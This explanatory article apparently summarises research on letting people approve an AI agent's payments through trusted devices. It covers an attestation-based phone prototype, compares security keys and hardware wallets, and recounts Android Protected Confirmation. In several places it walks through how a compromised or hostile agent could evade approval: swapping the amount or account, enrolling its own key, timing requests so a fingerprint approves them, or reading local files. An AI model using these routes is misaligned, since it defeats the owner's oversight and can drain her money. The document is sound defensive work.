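The bank can also use attestation to check whether anyone can copy the private key out of the device. This matters mainly when an employer or regulator requires a person to approve certain actions. An owner who wants the protection has no reason to give her key to the agent, but a bored employee might copy his key to the agent so that it could approve everything, then blame the agent if something went wrong. The researchers call a protocol strong if it rules this out, and weak if it protects only users who keep the key to themselves.

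Even a strong protocol assumes that the agent can't press a physical button. Someone could build a machine to press it, but it would be hard for them to claim that the agent had acted without their knowledge.

### Codes, security keys and hardware wallets

Breckenridge and colleagues checked existing products against these conditions. They counted a feature only if the service could verify it, since a bank can't rely on a trusted display without evidence that the device has one.

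| Method | Trusted display | Trusted input | Attested key | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text | No | No | No | No |
| Code from an authenticator app | No | No | No | No |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duo's phone app, with a fingerprint or face scan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| World's identity app | For some actions | No | If the service asks for it | No |
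| Ledger wallet, using a key that its owner can copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Ledger wallet, using a key that stays in the device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Wultra Talisman token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |

A code sent by email fails because an agent that handles the owner's mail can read it. Text messages are little better, since many people's texts also appear on their computers, and anyone can fake the sender's name. A code texted to an old phone that the agent can't reach would be harder to steal, but the bank can't tell what kind of phone the owner has.

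Authenticator apps show a new code every half minute or so, but the code isn't tied to a particular payment. A code that the owner types to pay a plumber would work equally well for a transfer to a forger. The agent may also be able to generate the codes itself, because the QR code that the laptop displayed during set-up contains the secret used to generate them.

A security key is a small device that plugs into the laptop and has a button. A person does press the button, and in a passkey sign-in the press sets the user-presence flag. But the key has no screen, so the owner relies on the laptop to tell her what she is approving. The agent can show her the payment to the plumber while it has the key sign a different one. Attestation doesn't solve this, because it shows only that the key is a genuine product.

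The same question arises for Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, in which the owner's passkey signs a hash, a short string calculated from the exact action. She can't read a hash, so she has to rely on the screen that shows her a summary of the action. The design therefore protects her much better if she approves on her phone than if she touches a security key plugged into the agent's laptop.

Duo's app comes close to qualifying because it shows the action on the phone and lets services require a fingerprint. Breckenridge and colleagues couldn't inspect its code, so they assumed that it signs what it displays. Duo's enrolment is weak because a code on the laptop's screen authorises the phone, so an agent that reads the code could enrol its own key. Duo may check for this on Android, but it gives the service no evidence that it does. A service that trusted Duo to carry out every check could get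 strong protection on Android.

Hardware wallets, which people buy to protect cryptocurrency, have their own screens and buttons. The laptop can't draw on the screen or press the buttons, and a secure chip holds the keys. A Ledger wallet can also attest to its keys. But most Ledger apps use keys that the owner can recover from a written list of words, so a careless or dishonest owner could give the list to the agent. Strong protection would require an app written for this purpose, which Ledger doesn't currently supply.

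The Wultra Talisman is a USB token that banks and companies issue to their customers. It displays the payment on its own screen and signs it only after the user enters a PIN on its keypad. This is very close to what the plumber's customer needs, but it helps her only if her bank issues one and she has it with her.

### Countersign

Most people already carry a phone, so Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign that uses an ordinary Android phone or iPhone as the trusted device. To enrol the owner's phone with her bank, Countersign would work as follows:

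1. The bank sends the phone a fresh challenge.
2. The Countersign app creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the phone's secure hardware, which won't export it.
3. The app returns the public key with attestation that includes the challenge.
4. The bank checks that the key is in secure hardware and that the genuine Countersign app created it. On Android, it also checks that using the key requires a fingerprint or face scan, and that nobody has modified the phone's operating system.

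When the agent later asks to pay the plumber, the bank sends the text of the request to the phone. The app displays this text, and the owner approves with her fingerprint. The secure hardware then signs exactly the text that the app displayed, and the bank verifies the signature before paying.

The fingerprint is the trusted input. The sensor sends its reading straight to the secure hardware, so an app can't simulate it. A screen tap wouldn't be enough, because phone agents commonly use accessibility services, which can tap and type in any app.

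The trusted display takes more work, because phones have no screen area that software can't draw on. Countersign uses attestation to show that the genuine app is drawing the request on an unmodified system. Another app could still draw its own text over the request, which is called an overlay. On Android, Countersign blocks overlays and checks at the moment of approval that nothing covers its window. iOS doesn't let apps draw over each other.

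Other apps may still be able to read the request on the screen, which would reveal whom the owner is paying. This doesn't endanger the payment, because the owner approves it with a fingerprint and there is no secret code for the agent to steal.

The core logic takes about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app. The researchers argue that companies such as Duo already have most of the necessary components and could add an approval mode that meets the conditions. That seems plausible, although banks would still have to change their own systems.

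### Limits on Android and iPhone

The guarantees depend on the phone's operating system, and they differ between the two kinds of phone:

| | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Can the service check that the operating system is intact? | Yes, at enrolment and again at each approval | No |
| How does it know that each use needs a fingerprint or face scan? | The hardware attests to it | The app claims it |
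| How long could an attack on the system go unnoticed? | Since the phone last started | Since enrolment |

The iPhone's weakness comes from how Apple's attestation works. It can show that an app is genuine, but not whether the phone is jailbroken (modified to remove Apple's restrictions on the operating system). The attested key also can't require a face or fingerprint scan. Countersign therefore uses it to certify a second key that does, and the service has to rely on the app to report that requirement correctly.

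Android's checks, even fresh ones, can also miss an attack on the kernel that happens after the phone starts, because that is when the phone verifies its operating system. Restarting the phone fixes this unless the attacker can break in again.

On both phones, the weakest point is the connection between what the screen shows and what the secure hardware signs. The hardware can confirm that the owner gave her fingerprint, but it has no record of what was on the screen. An attacker who controlled the operating system could show her the payment to the plumber while getting the hardware to sign a forged one.

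Countersign also depends on Google and Apple, whose servers issue the attestations. If those servers are down, nobody can enrol. The prototype has no way to recover a lost key, so an owner who lost her phone would have to enrol a new one. A bank that made this too easy would give the agent a way to bypass the system.

### The history of Android Protected Confirmation

Google once had a better solution to the display problem, a feature announced in *Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) that showed the request outside the main operating system. The phone handed control to a small, separate system in protected hardware, which displayed the text, took the user's answer and signed the text and the answer together.

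Android's Protected Confirmation showed a prompt next to the power button, which the user pressed twice to confirm, 9to5Google reported. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the result was reliable even if an attacker had taken over Android and its kernel. Manufacturers that offered the feature had to make sure the kernel couldn't imitate the user's button presses.

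The signature covered exactly what the user had read. An app could attach other data to a request, but Google's developer guide, *Android Protected Confirmation*, warned services never to assume that this data matched the text on the screen. If the text read "pay the plumber" and the account number was only in the attached data, the user hadn't confirmed that number.

Royal Bank of Canada wanted to use the feature for transfers between people, and the medical company Insulet demonstrated it for confirming an insulin dose. But few developers adopted it, and by 2023 Google's Pixel was still the only brand of phone that supported it, according to the Taiwanese report *Google 居然默默砍了 Android 內建的安全交易保護機制,因為都沒其他人想採納* (2024).

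Google has since deprecated the feature, meaning it discourages developers from using it and may remove it. According to a developer's note preserved in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, each manufacturer had to write and maintain its own display code for the protected hardware, which was expensive, and app developers preferred other mechanisms, such as keys that require a fingerprint. The note acknowledges that these mechanisms are less secure but more widely available.

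Google dropped the feature because of cost and low demand, and the note mentions no security failure. In 2018, an app developer could reasonably assume that the person holding the phone was operating it, so the extra protection seemed to guard against a rare kind of malware. Agents that operate apps weaken that assumption. Breckenridge and colleagues want Google to restore or replace the feature and Apple to offer an equivalent.

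### Paying the invoice from a laptop or a phone

Suppose the owner's bank supports Countersign and she asks the agent to pay the plumber. The table shows what happens if the agent is on her laptop, if it is an ordinary app on the phone she uses for approvals, and if it has taken control of that phone's operating system.

| What the agent does | Agent on the laptop | Agent as an app on the phone | Agent in control of the phone |
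|---|---|---|---|
| Requests 2,400 dollars instead of 240 | The phone shows 2,400 | The phone shows 2,400 | The phone may show 240 |
| Tries to approve the payment itself | It can't supply her fingerprint | It can't supply her fingerprint | It can wait for her to approve something else |
| Requests a payment to a forger's account | The phone shows that account | The phone shows that account | The phone may show the plumber's |
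| Stops the request from reaching her | The bank doesn't pay | The bank doesn't pay | The bank doesn't pay |

Countersign handles the laptop case best. The agent can alter everything on the laptop's screen, but the owner doesn't need to trust that screen because she only has to read the amount and the account on her phone.

This protection depends on enrolment, because the proof assumes that the bank already knows which phone is hers. If she enrols through a laptop session that the agent controls, an attacker could enrol his own phone, and its attestation would be genuine. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling before the agent has any control of the laptop. Enrolling at a branch would also work. The bank should be just as strict when somebody asks to add or replace a phone.

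An agent on the phone is more worrying because it shares a device with the approval app. If the agent is an ordinary app and the operating system hasn't been compromised, Countersign should still work. The agent can read the request, but it can't cover the text or provide the fingerprint. However, it might time a payment request to appear just as the owner is about to unlock her password manager with a fingerprint. She could then touch the sensor and approve the payment without meaning to, even though the phone showed the correct text.

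Once the agent controls the phone's operating system, the phone no longer counts as a separate device. It is another machine between her and the bank, so the theorem about the laptop applies to it too. She would need something else that the agent can't reach, such as a Talisman or a second phone. Protected Confirmation would also have helped, because its display didn't depend on the operating system.

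An owner whose agent runs on her phone could reasonably accept Countersign's protection for a small bill, since taking over an up-to-date phone is difficult. A separate device is worth the trouble for a payment that involves her life savings.

### What the proof leaves out

Tying an approval to a request shows that the owner saw the request and approved it, but not that she read it carefully. People approve many harmful requests even when the prompt describes them accurately. The agent can also send any number of requests, so a service should limit how often it asks her for approval.

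The proof doesn't cover the wording of the request either. A trusted display could show "Approve invoice 1187" with a valid signature, and she would still know almost nothing about what she was approving. A bank could instead write "Pay 240 dollars to account 5520 4471, which you have never paid before". The bank should write this text itself, because a trusted display doesn't help if the agent writes it. Breckenridge and colleagues found this problem in World's own software for approving agents' actions, where the app displays a summary that the agent wrote.

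Even a well-worded approval request may not protect her from a forged invoice, because the account number on her phone will match the one on the invoice. The warning about a new account is more useful, because it gives her a reason to call the plumber.

The proof also treats each approval separately. Suppose a user approves two requests, one to cancel a scheduled payment to a plumber and one to pay him today. If the agent blocks the approval for the cancellation but lets the one for the payment through, the plumber gets paid twice, even though the user approved everything the bank did. A bank could avoid this by combining the two steps into one request.

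The bank also decides which actions need approval. If it requires her fingerprint only for payments to other people, the agent can still move money from her savings to her current account without it.

Files on the laptop are a larger gap. A bank can refuse to pay until it has a valid proof, but no outside service controls access to a tax return stored on the laptop. If the agent controls the laptop, it can open the file without anyone's approval. Breckenridge and colleagues note that protecting local files would require a local service isolated from the agent.

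Corner and Noble's wrist token could tie an approval to what the user saw if it had a trusted display that named the folder before she released its key. But once she agreed, the agent could copy every file in the folder. It could also delete the encrypted files at any time, since deleting a file doesn't require the key.
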